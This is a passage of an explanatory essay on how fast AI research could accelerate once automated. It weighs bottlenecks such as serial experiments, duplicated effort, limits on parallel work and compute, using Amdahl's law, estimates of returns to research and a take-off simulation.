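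In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed conditions that keep the best competitor close to the others. Firms that buy from each other share in each other's success. Information leaks let rivals copy whatever works, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to use. He thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry spread to many peoples, while the form of life we all descend from seems to have wiped out every other. An AI lab that made a discovery would usually gain more by selling or trading it than by hiding it, so no single system would get far ahead.

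Yudkowsky agreed that knowledge leaks between human groups. He later used this to explain why the richest country doesn't keep pulling further ahead, as we might expect if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. Countries that are behind can import what others have learned, which is how China grew much faster than Australia. Where there was little contact, as between Europe and the Americas before Columbus, the gaps became enormous.

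But he thought gains in AI would spread less easily. A country can't redesign its scientists' brains, so its advantage is mostly knowledge, which others can copy, whereas an AI system can keep its gains in its own design. He also expected AI projects to differ so much in their basic design that an improvement to one would often be useless to another.

To show how much a short lead could matter, he imagined uploads, human minds running as software, that think 10,000 times as fast as people. A group with a fifty-minute lead would have almost a year of thinking time before its rivals caught up. If it found two more 50 per cent improvements in that time, on top of the one that gave it the lead, it would be more than three times as fast as its rivals.

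His prediction about design has held up poorly so far. Most leading language models are variants of the Transformer, so a training method that works for one company has a good chance of working for another. This is the kind of shared standard Hanson had in mind. But AI companies have become secretive about their methods, and they can use a discovery without revealing it.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less than they seemed to. Yudkowsky accepted that a 50 per cent advantage wouldn't keep growing if a group got most of its useful research from outside, and Hanson accepted that a group could win enormous wealth if it alone made the last key breakthrough. They disagreed about how much of the necessary progress a leading AI project could make by itself. A large lab with millions of automated researchers might make most of the software progress it needs, but it would still depend on companies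 such as TSMC for chips.

Locality also matters less to the speed of a take-off than the dispute suggests. Yudkowsky noted that many AI projects could trade improvements with each other and take off together. If Hanson is right about trade, every lab benefits from the others' discoveries, which could speed up all of them. Dissemination slows a take-off only if the next step has to wait for it, and a leading lab can build on its own discoveries before its rivals learn about them.

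### Four months behind

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give us some idea of how fast ability spreads between companies. The research organisation Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many tests of ability. Its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI researchers Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

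For each day up to 28 May, Emberson and Edwards took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test favors open models, and the lag rises to six months if an open model has to outscore the model it is catching up with. The average gap of 8 points on the index is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

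Other comparisons give broadly similar results:

- Interconnects puts the gap on the same index at roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. It warns that the tests run every model in a simple standard set-up, without the software that developers train it to use.
- yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.
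- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for skill in cyber security, as of October 2026.
- *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Together, these estimates put the lag between three months and a little under a year. Such a short lag supports Hanson's view, since no company has so far kept a level of ability to itself for long.

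The lag doesn't measure how long a particular discovery takes to reach other developers, because an open developer might match a closed model by reading papers, hiring someone, training on the closed model's answers, finding a different method or buying more chips. The lag is counted from a model's release, although the company's researchers may have been using the model for some time by then, and Epoch AI notes that the leading labs don't release all of their best models. The lag also leaves out how far the closed companies are behind one another, which matters more if one of them is about to automate its research.

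The same lag in months also amounts to a larger lead when progress speeds up. If the leading company moved at ten times today's pace and its rivals still needed four months to catch up, its lead would equal forty months of progress at today's pace. Yudkowsky's fifty-minute example shows the same effect on a less realistic scale. Rivals would probably speed up too, because a company four months behind would soon have its own automated researchers, and the lag might shrink to weeks. It would shrink much less if the leader also had most of the chips.

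## Steps that must be done in order

Premise 5 of the bottleneck argument is that many steps in AI research have to happen in order. Researchers often can't choose the next experiment until the last one has finished, so even a lab that never waited for anyone outside would still have to wait for its own experiments.

The serial depth of a piece of research is the number of steps that must wait for the result of an earlier step. It has little to do with the amount of work. Training a thousand small networks, each with different settings, is a lot of work with no serial depth, because a lab with enough chips can train them all at once. Choosing a network design, then the best data for that design, then the best training schedule for both may take far less work, but each choice has to wait for the one before it.

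Serial depth depends on a lab's tools as well as on the problem. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, which would eliminate some of the rounds.

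Each AI experiment also involves steps that must be done in order. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that machine learning has advanced through massive parallelization. But a training run still adjusts the network's weights many times, one after another. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but Trammell points out that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one.

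### Amdahl's law

Computer designers have a formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster. Gene Amdahl made the argument behind it in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a fraction *f* of the original time goes on work that becomes *S* times as fast, and the rest stays the same, then

total speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

As *S* grows, *f*/*S* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*). Duraisamy (2025) applies the formula to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. If AI makes 40 per cent of the work 90 times as fast, the whole job is only about 65 per cent faster.

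A project of 20 steps that must be done in order, each with four days of thinking and a one-day experiment, would take 100 days. If the researchers thought 100 times as fast, the four days of thinking would become about an hour, but each experiment would still take a day. The project would then take 20.8 days, a speed-up of 4.8. Thinking 1,000 times as fast would save less than another day. The speed-up can't exceed a factor of 5 however fast the researchers think, because the experiments alone take 20 days.

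| What changes | Days per step | Steps | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking is 100 times as fast | 1.04 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Fast thinking, and experiments take half as long | 0.54 | 20 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Fast thinking, and better judgement removes half the steps | 1.04 | 10 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| All three | 0.54 | 10 | 5.4 | 18.5 |
| All three, but experiments take a tenth as long | 0.14 | 10 | 1.4 | 71 |

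The limit of 5 applies only to a fixed plan. Once thinking is fast, experiments take up nearly all the time, so halving their length or number almost doubles the speed of the project. A lab can shorten experiments by writing faster code, stopping hopeless runs early or testing ideas on smaller models. But tests on smaller models can make good ideas look weak, since the most valuable ideas of the past decade looked much less impressive at small scale.

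Fast researchers can also improve their judgement by thinking for longer. Suppose they spend ten times as much thought on each step as in the second row of the table, and can therefore skip half the experiments. The project then takes 14 days instead of 20.8, even though each step takes longer. The economic counterpart of Amdahl's law allows for substituting thought for experiments in this way. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) models the effect of AI on a field as depending on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's formula includes only the first two, because it takes the list of tasks as given.

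### Running later steps early

Some research steps are done in order only because the researcher has a single machine. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on many chips, tested this with an AI agent that edits a training program, runs a five-minute experiment, and keeps the change if it helps. SkyPilot reports that with 16 chips the agent took about 8 hours to reach a result that a simulated one-at-a-time search reached in about 72 hours. At one point the agent tested six network widths at the same time and chose the best, which took one round of testing instead of six.

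Sixteen chips therefore gave a ninefold speed-up. If Amdahl's law explains the whole shortfall, about 5 per cent of the original work had to be done in order, and no number of chips would have made the search more than about 19 times as fast. Some of the shortfall may instead come from tests that a more patient agent would have skipped. This was a company's own trial on tiny experiments, with a simulated comparison, so it is weak evidence of how much leading labs could speed up their research by adding chips.

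A lab can start a step before it has the result the step depends on. If each experiment has a yes-or-no result, and the lab knows what it would try after either one, it can run both follow-ups in advance. Covering ten steps this way takes 1,023 experiments instead of ten, but they all run at the same time, so the 20 days of experiments in the example would shrink to two.

Chip designers use the same trick, called speculative execution, in which a computer begins tasks before it knows whether earlier ones will interfere with them. I-Connect007, a trade outlet, describes a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that does this. The best parallel version of one common method for a problem called max flow had run only 8 times as fast on 256 processors, after decades of research. The new system raised that to 322 times. (The figure exceeds the number of processors, so dividing up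 the work can't account for all of it.)

The number of experiments needed to guess ahead rises very quickly. If each experiment has ten possible results instead of two, covering ten steps takes more than a billion experiments. The lab must also list the possible results in advance, and the most useful result is often one that nobody expected. Trammell considers the extreme case of skipping research and trying every possible model. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with 10 trillion weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

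### More, faster or better researchers

A company with automated researchers can run more copies, run each copy faster, or improve their judgement. The estimate that one company's chips could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers combines all three into one number, but each has a quite different effect on a project with many steps that must be done in order.

More workers help where the thinking can be divided. If 100 people could split the four days of thought in each step perfectly, they would do as well as one person who thinks 100 times as fast. They usually can't, because later parts of an argument build on earlier ones. The fast worker doesn't have to divide the thinking, and can do in turn whatever the 100 would have done together. Speed is therefore worth at least as much as numbers, unless the 100 people bring different ideas. More capable workers can remove steps, which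 neither speed nor numbers does directly.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes the preference for quality to an extreme, arguing that if experiments are what holds research back, a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's. That would be right if experiments already took up all the time. In the 20-step example they take up a fifth of it, and faster thinking makes the project almost five times as fast even if the ideas are no better.

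The number of researchers matters more over a longer period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency gains, which let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, from capability gains, which make each researcher more capable. It compares efficiency gains to population growth. In its model, ideas keep getting harder to find, so steady exponential progress needs an ever larger research workforce. Without efficiency gains, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and growth slows even as they become more capable. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double both efficiency and capability.

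The two claims are compatible. At any moment, a lab short of experiments gains most from better researchers, but over many rounds of improvement it may need more researchers too.

### Duplicated effort

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output. Doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because two teams might discover the same algorithm in the same month, and as Trammell notes, two papers that describe it are worth no more than one.

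Economists represent this loss with a parameter usually written λ (lambda). In the form that Cunningham and colleagues give, following earlier work by the economist Charles Jones,

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the current amount of research labour and A is the current efficiency of the algorithms. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41 per cent, and if λ is 0, adding researchers doesn't raise it at all.

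The other parameter, β, describes how much harder improvement becomes as the easy ideas run out. It is easy to confuse with λ because both can make a larger research budget yield less than expected. Better coordination could prevent two teams from finding the same thing at once, a loss that λ accounts for. It wouldn't help a lone researcher who finds this year's problem harder than last year's, which is an effect of β.

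Small differences in λ hardly matter when a lab hires a few more people. They matter enormously when it adds researchers by the million.

| λ | Rate with 100 times the researchers | Rate with 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 631 times |

The formula also implies that, as long as λ is above 0, enough researchers can achieve any speed of progress. With λ at 0.5, a lab could make a year's progress in a minute by employing about 276 billion times as many researchers. Nobody meant the formula to describe such cases, but models of an intelligence explosion extend it a long way toward them.

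### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, proposed a different rule in July 2026. He adds an input that he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets a project divide its work, carry it out, coordinate it and put the results together. Effective research is then the smaller of two quantities:

effective research = min(raw research inputs, what parallelization technology can absorb)

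Suppose a lab has 20 million automated researchers, but its tools can keep only 10,000 of them usefully busy. The lab progresses only as fast as it would with 10,000 researchers. Adding more researchers doesn't help, but doubling the capacity of the tools doubles the rate of useful work. Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example of parallelization technology because they coordinate many AI agents on one project, which lets the project use more computing power at once.

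He thinks such tools have improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than the tools did. Automation could reverse this, since a lab might add researchers far faster than it learns to organise them. Working out how to organise them is also a research problem, with the same constraints as any other.

What happens next depends on how fast the ceiling rises.

- If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as effective research inputs, the ceiling doesn't interfere. The standard models are right, and whether there is an explosion depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.
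- If it improves more quickly than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only quickly enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't go on accelerating.

Trammell's model changes how we should read past evidence. Economists have assessed whether an explosion is likely by asking whether the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. If it has grown more slowly, both his model and the standard one predict that self-improvement on fixed inputs will not explode. If it has grown faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, but his leaves the question open. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion, and he doesn't claim that the ceiling will necessarily even delay it. But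 he complains that hardly anyone has studied how high the ceiling is.

Copies of one AI model share its biases, so many of them may pursue the same mistaken idea. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He calls today's lack of diversity a severe limitation but expects it to ease, because neural networks are much easier to reshape than brains. An AI team could eventually think in more varied ways than a human team of the same size. Some agents have produced more original ideas once a judge rejected their obvious ones, which is a small step towards this.

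Machines may also be far easier to coordinate than people, because copies can share what they know without years of education and presumably won't leave to found a rival company. Trammell expects that switching from human to machine researchers could cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together productively.

Human teams may instead shrink as AI improves. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models people who each direct AI agents and must combine their results. As the agents improve, each person produces more, and combining the results takes more work. Under Liang's assumptions, the fastest team for a job of 5,000 decisions has 100 people without AI, and 18 when agents multiply each person's output by ten. The smaller team takes only 45 per cent less time, despite the tenfold gain. Fourie, in *AI and the Research Team*, finds that the best team size can grow before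 it shrinks, because cheaper execution lets a laboratory take on more work before automation reduces the need for members.

In both models, people cause the crowding. If agents also do the combining, crowding should decrease, and Trammell's one-time jump could be very large. A take-off needs only a limited number of doublings, so a ceiling a thousand times higher than today's might not slow progress until after the most important part of the take-off. If the jump is only tenfold, the ceiling would limit progress almost as soon as automation began.

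### An experiment with growing teams of agents

Trammell proposes to measure the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period. Researchers could see how progress grows with group size, and at what point extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. They could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how far that point moves. Because every group starts from the same place and has the same time, the test helps to separate duplicated effort from the growing difficulty of the problem.

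The problem he suggests is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers already compete to train such a model to a set quality in the shortest time on eight chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts how the record fell. An early version took the equivalent of 45 minutes in 2024. Collaborators cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds by accumulating many separate changes.

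Trammell suggests in the full paper that the history of the contest could be informative too. People could have found the improvements all at the same time if they work independently, but probably had to find them in sequence if each helps only when earlier ones are in place. The small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested offer a hint, because their gains overlapped, as we would expect from partial substitutes. Such changes can be useful without one another, so a large workforce could look for them in parallel. But the test can't show whether people had to see one idea working before they could think of the next.

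Existing trials with agents resemble the proposed experiment but do not answer its question. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. They made about 10,000 runs, and the better one lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a gain of 2 per cent. That is a small gain for so many runs, but people had already found the easier improvements, and two agents are too few to test the effect of crowding. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It proposes to find the budget at which people become better value than agents. This would help compare the two, but spending over time does not separate the effect of a larger team from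 the effect of harder problems.

### Whether insights have to come one at a time

*The Novelty Bottleneck* makes a stronger claim about order. Liang divides work into routine decisions, which an AI agent can predict from what it already knows, and novel ones, which it can't. Agents can divide the routine work among themselves. If that work makes up 90 per cent of scientific labour, and the other 10 per cent consists of insights that must come one after another, Amdahl's law limits the total speed-up to a factor of ten. Liang uses this to explain a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could fit a century of progress in biology into five to ten years.

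Liang thinks new AI architectures and training methods come from the novel part. Each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before, so adding more agents doesn't help, but making an agent faster does. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year's worth of insights in less than four days, so the take-off would be fast by human standards but slow relative to the system's own speed of thought.

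Liang's position therefore supports premise 5 but removes much of its force. Steps that involve only thinking don't hold back a machine that thinks quickly enough, even if they must be done in order. The order causes long delays only when each step includes something that faster thinking can't speed up, such as a training run, and Liang's model leaves out physical and other real-world waits.

The assumption that insights must come in order also needs more support than Liang gives it. The model treats a task as a set of roughly independent decisions, and the team version divides all of them, including the novel ones, among the members. Independent decisions don't have to be made in order, so the assumption is a separate claim about how discovery works that doesn't follow from the equations.

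Some discoveries depend on earlier ones. DeepMind's researchers couldn't have corrected the rule for dividing a training budget before somebody had proposed it. But more researchers can shorten the search for the next discovery even when each one depends on the last. Suppose one attempt takes a month and has a 1 per cent chance of success. A lone researcher will need 100 months on average. A hundred researchers making independent attempts will need about 1.6 months, and a thousand will almost always succeed in the first month. A sequence of 20 such discoveries would take the lone researcher more than 160 years on average and the thousand researchers about 20 months.

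Adding researchers can't cut the time for each link below one month, the length of a single attempt. Once that limit is reached, only faster thinking and shorter experiments help. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a hundred copies of a model come up with only ten different approaches, each insight takes over ten months instead of 1.6. Liang is right that adding researchers eventually stops helping, but it takes many more than one to reach that point, and more still if the copies think differently.

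### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland examine the value of faster staff by asking what a company would lose if its staff were slower. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
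| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Quality of researchers | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | All world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company once it has 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should also speed research up at least about tenfold, and his best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than today's companies but AutomatedCorp hardly faster has to explain why extra labour stops being useful at almost exactly the amount we have now.

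The comparison already allows for duplicated effort. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, which has only five times as many as SlowCorp. This roughly amounts to a λ of 0.7 for the smaller companies and 0.3 for the larger ones, so each difference in headcount has about a threefold effect. Greenblatt also assumes that the AI researchers are no longer held back by thinking too much alike.

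Greenblatt considers several reasons why the two steps might still differ. A week may be too short for people to start anything. A few outstanding researchers may matter more than a better average, and SlowCorp has lost them all. Today's companies may also have balanced their spending on staff and chips, so that a large change in either direction does harm. Similarly, a wheat farm suffers badly if it loses most of its water but gains little from having 100 times as much. He doubts that this last reason matters much, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 and both inputs have remained useful throughout.

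Serial depth makes the objection more precise. If thinking in the 20-step project were 50 times slower than today, each step would take 201 days and the project would take 40 times as long. If thinking were 50 times faster, the project would take 21.6 days, making it only 4.6 times faster. Slower thinking would therefore cripple a company, while faster thinking would give it a modest gain. This difference doesn't require a coincidence, because the wait for experiments stays the same however fast the thinking is.

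Greenblatt would reply that we don't know how close we are to that limit. He imagines aliens who have the same chips as us but think 50 times more slowly. They could make the same argument that faster researchers would help little, and they would be wrong, because humans think that much faster and do much better. He is sceptical of anyone who claims to know, without experiments, that the returns run out near the human level.

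The example of the aliens shows that the argument from symmetry can't locate the limit. Until we know how much of the work consists of waiting, the argument gives us no more reason to expect a speed-up of 20 than one of 5. Greenblatt also tells readers to ignore any advantage that AutomatedCorp would get from 50 years of uninterrupted computing, so its experiments don't speed up just because its staff do. But he expects experiments to need much less computing by then. In his scenario, training a model about as good as GPT-4 takes some 15,000 hours on a single chip, or about six days on 100 chips. A researcher working 50 times as fast would experience those six days as ten months. If the same run were spread perfectly over 10,000 chips, it would take an hour and a half, which would feel like three days.

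By Amdahl's law, making staff 50 times as fast, with no other change, gives a 20-fold speed-up only if waiting takes up no more than about 3 per cent of the time today. If better judgement also halves the number of steps, waiting can take up as much as 8 per cent. A company could measure this share in its own projects by recording how long its researchers have nothing useful to do while they wait for a result.

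## What the bottlenecks do to the speed of a take-off

Even if we knew that research would become 20 times as fast on the day AI took it over, we wouldn't know how long a take-off would last. The pace could keep rising, because better AI software amounts to a larger and more capable workforce, or it could fall as that workforce uses up the easier improvements. Economists compare these two effects using a single number, *r*, which lets them turn premise 1 of the bottleneck argument into a forecast of the take-off's length in months or years.

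### How *r* sets the pace

The returns to research effort, *r*, measure how many times the quality of AI software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Quality means how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count software as twice as good when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the copies improve in some other equally valuable way.

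Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. If *r* is 2, doubling total effort doubles quality twice, so a single doubling of quality needs the total to grow by a factor of only 2^(1/2), or about 1.41. For any *r*, the factor is 2^(1/*r*). Since the total grows by this factor with every doubling of quality, the amount of new effort that each doubling needs grows by the same factor. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled, because the workforce is the software. Dividing effort by workforce gives the time:

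time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The multiplier is 0.71 when *r* is 2, exactly 1 when *r* is 1, and 1.35 when *r* is 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the three cases soon diverge.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
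|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.5 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 20 months | 4.9 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good. When *r* is 2, the tenth doubling takes eight days, but training a leading model takes three months. If every doubling took at least three months, all ten would take 34 months instead of 20. This minimum adds about a year, whereas lowering *r* from 2 to 0.7 adds 25 years. In this model, weak carry-over slows a take-off far more than delays between steps do.

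The formula assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If they duplicate each other's work, the exponent becomes λ(1/*r* − 1), where λ is the measure of duplication from the previous section. With λ at 0.5, the multiplier for *r* = 2 is 0.84 instead of 0.71, and for *r* = 0.7 it is 1.16 instead of 1.35. For a given *r*, duplication makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual. It also lowers *r*, which equals λ divided by β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

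Chan and colleagues use this model to estimate how soon progress could become ten times as fast. They average published estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an *r* of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast.

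The weak point is the value of λ, 1.40. It implies that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace of research, which is hard to reconcile with duplicated effort. With Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.6 and the same *r*, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last, and research reaches the tenfold pace after about three years instead of a year and a half. But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out any jump in speed when AI takes over the research, so their estimate is conservative in that respect.

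### What the estimates of *r* rest on

No lab has fully automated its research yet, so every estimate of *r* comes from research by people. Researchers usually divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI does this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which also collects other researchers' estimates. He estimates that each year AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed task and research staff at leading companies grow by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07.

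| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden, all AI software | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The ranges aren't all of the same statistical kind, but only one excludes values below 1. So we can't tell from these figures whether software progress would speed up or slow down once AI did all the research.

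Davidson and Houlden show how much judgement goes into such a number. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to allow for better post-training. Then they cut it to 3 because, in the case they study, the supply of compute for experiments stops growing. They cut it again to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger computers on which to discover new methods. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because returns probably get worse as software improves, to get 1.2. Each step is reasonable, but a modest change to any of them could take the result below 1.

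The reduction for larger computers is particularly well founded, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable discoveries of the past decade helped mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the same reason why existing estimates may be too high. They also list reasons why the estimates could be too low, including that most ignore post-training and better software for using tools. The measure of effort is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work proved useful.

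Estimates based on people also include some limits that AI may not share. If human researchers have had to specialise more and more, each one's contribution has probably shrunk, lowering the measured *r*. A model that has learned the literature of every field wouldn't lose output in this way. Premises 3 and 4 of the bottleneck argument, about specialists and dissemination, are therefore already partly built into the estimates, and subtracting more for them risks counting them twice.

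### When experiments run short

So far the only input considered has been research labour. Labs also need experiment compute, the computing power they use to test research ideas. The number of automated researchers may grow very quickly, but without new chips the supply of experiment compute does not.

The effect depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. For example, researchers with plenty of time to think might choose their experiments so well that they need only a few. Inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other, just as extra drivers are of little use to a taxi company with no extra cars. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

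The table shows what happens when a lab gets 1,000 times as much labour but no more compute, if the two inputs start out equally important.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 (the borderline) | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 (substitutes) | 266 times | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this implies for self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, an explosion happens whenever *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this condition implausible, because it would allow a fixed number of human researchers to cause an explosion without any help from AI.

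The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. It compares each company's compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. If a company buys a lot more compute per employee when compute gets relatively cheaper, it is treating compute and labour as substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu made this comparison in two ways and got opposite results. When they measured compute by the number of calculations, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. σ was −0.10 when they instead used the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

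The two answers differ because, relative to researchers' pay, calculations became much cheaper over the decade while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute over the same period. Measured by the falling price of a calculation, that growing share means they were using compute in place of researchers. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near their size rose, and measured by that price, the same growing share means companies couldn't easily do without compute.

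The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Even the ratio for OpenAI is in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would cancel out of the calculation, so the error matters only if the true ratio changed over the years.

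The speed of a take-off therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be to give useful results. If small experiments are usually enough, automated researchers can run many of them on today's chips. The supply of chips limits progress if only large experiments are useful, however many researchers there are. A lab could raise this limit by learning to predict from small experiments what will work at full size, but a single improvement in prediction would raise it only once. For progress to keep accelerating, the predictions would have to keep improving as fast as the workforce grew.

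### Forethought's simulation

In a paper published by Forethought, Davidson and Houlden take a middle position on experiment compute by setting σ to 1. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour with the same chips.

In their simple economic model, this makes software progress about 15 times as fast. Faster thinking contributes a factor of 5.5 and the extra workers a factor of 2.8. Compute limits both gains, and parallel workers also duplicate each other's efforts. Other methods gave broadly similar results. Five AI researchers surveyed expected overall progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, that average implies a tenfold speed-up for software alone. Researchers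 interviewed for *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, thought they would work 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. From this and a few other assumptions, the scenario's forecasters estimated a factor of 21. Davidson and Houlden settled on a more cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

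What happens next depends on *r* and on how much room for improvement is left. Software can't improve for ever, since no program will let a pocket calculator match a human expert. In the simulation, *r* therefore falls with each doubling and reaches zero when software is as good as it can be.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that limit is by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ calculations over a lifetime of learning, and they suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸. AI could then become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. It could surpass that level by studying better material, concentrating on relevant subjects and using learning methods that are impossible in a brain. Altogether, they allow for a further improvement of between a millionfold and 10¹⁶-fold, which would take 6 to 16 years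 at recent rates. They call this the most uncertain part of the model and acknowledge a fair amount of guesswork.

They then ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges.

| Progress at recent rates | Share of runs that fit it into one year | Share that fit it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| 10 years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

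For comparison, GPT-2 came out about three years before the first version of ChatGPT, which came out about three years before OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Making thirty years of progress in one year would require a 10³⁰-fold gain in efficiency or a completely new approach to AI.

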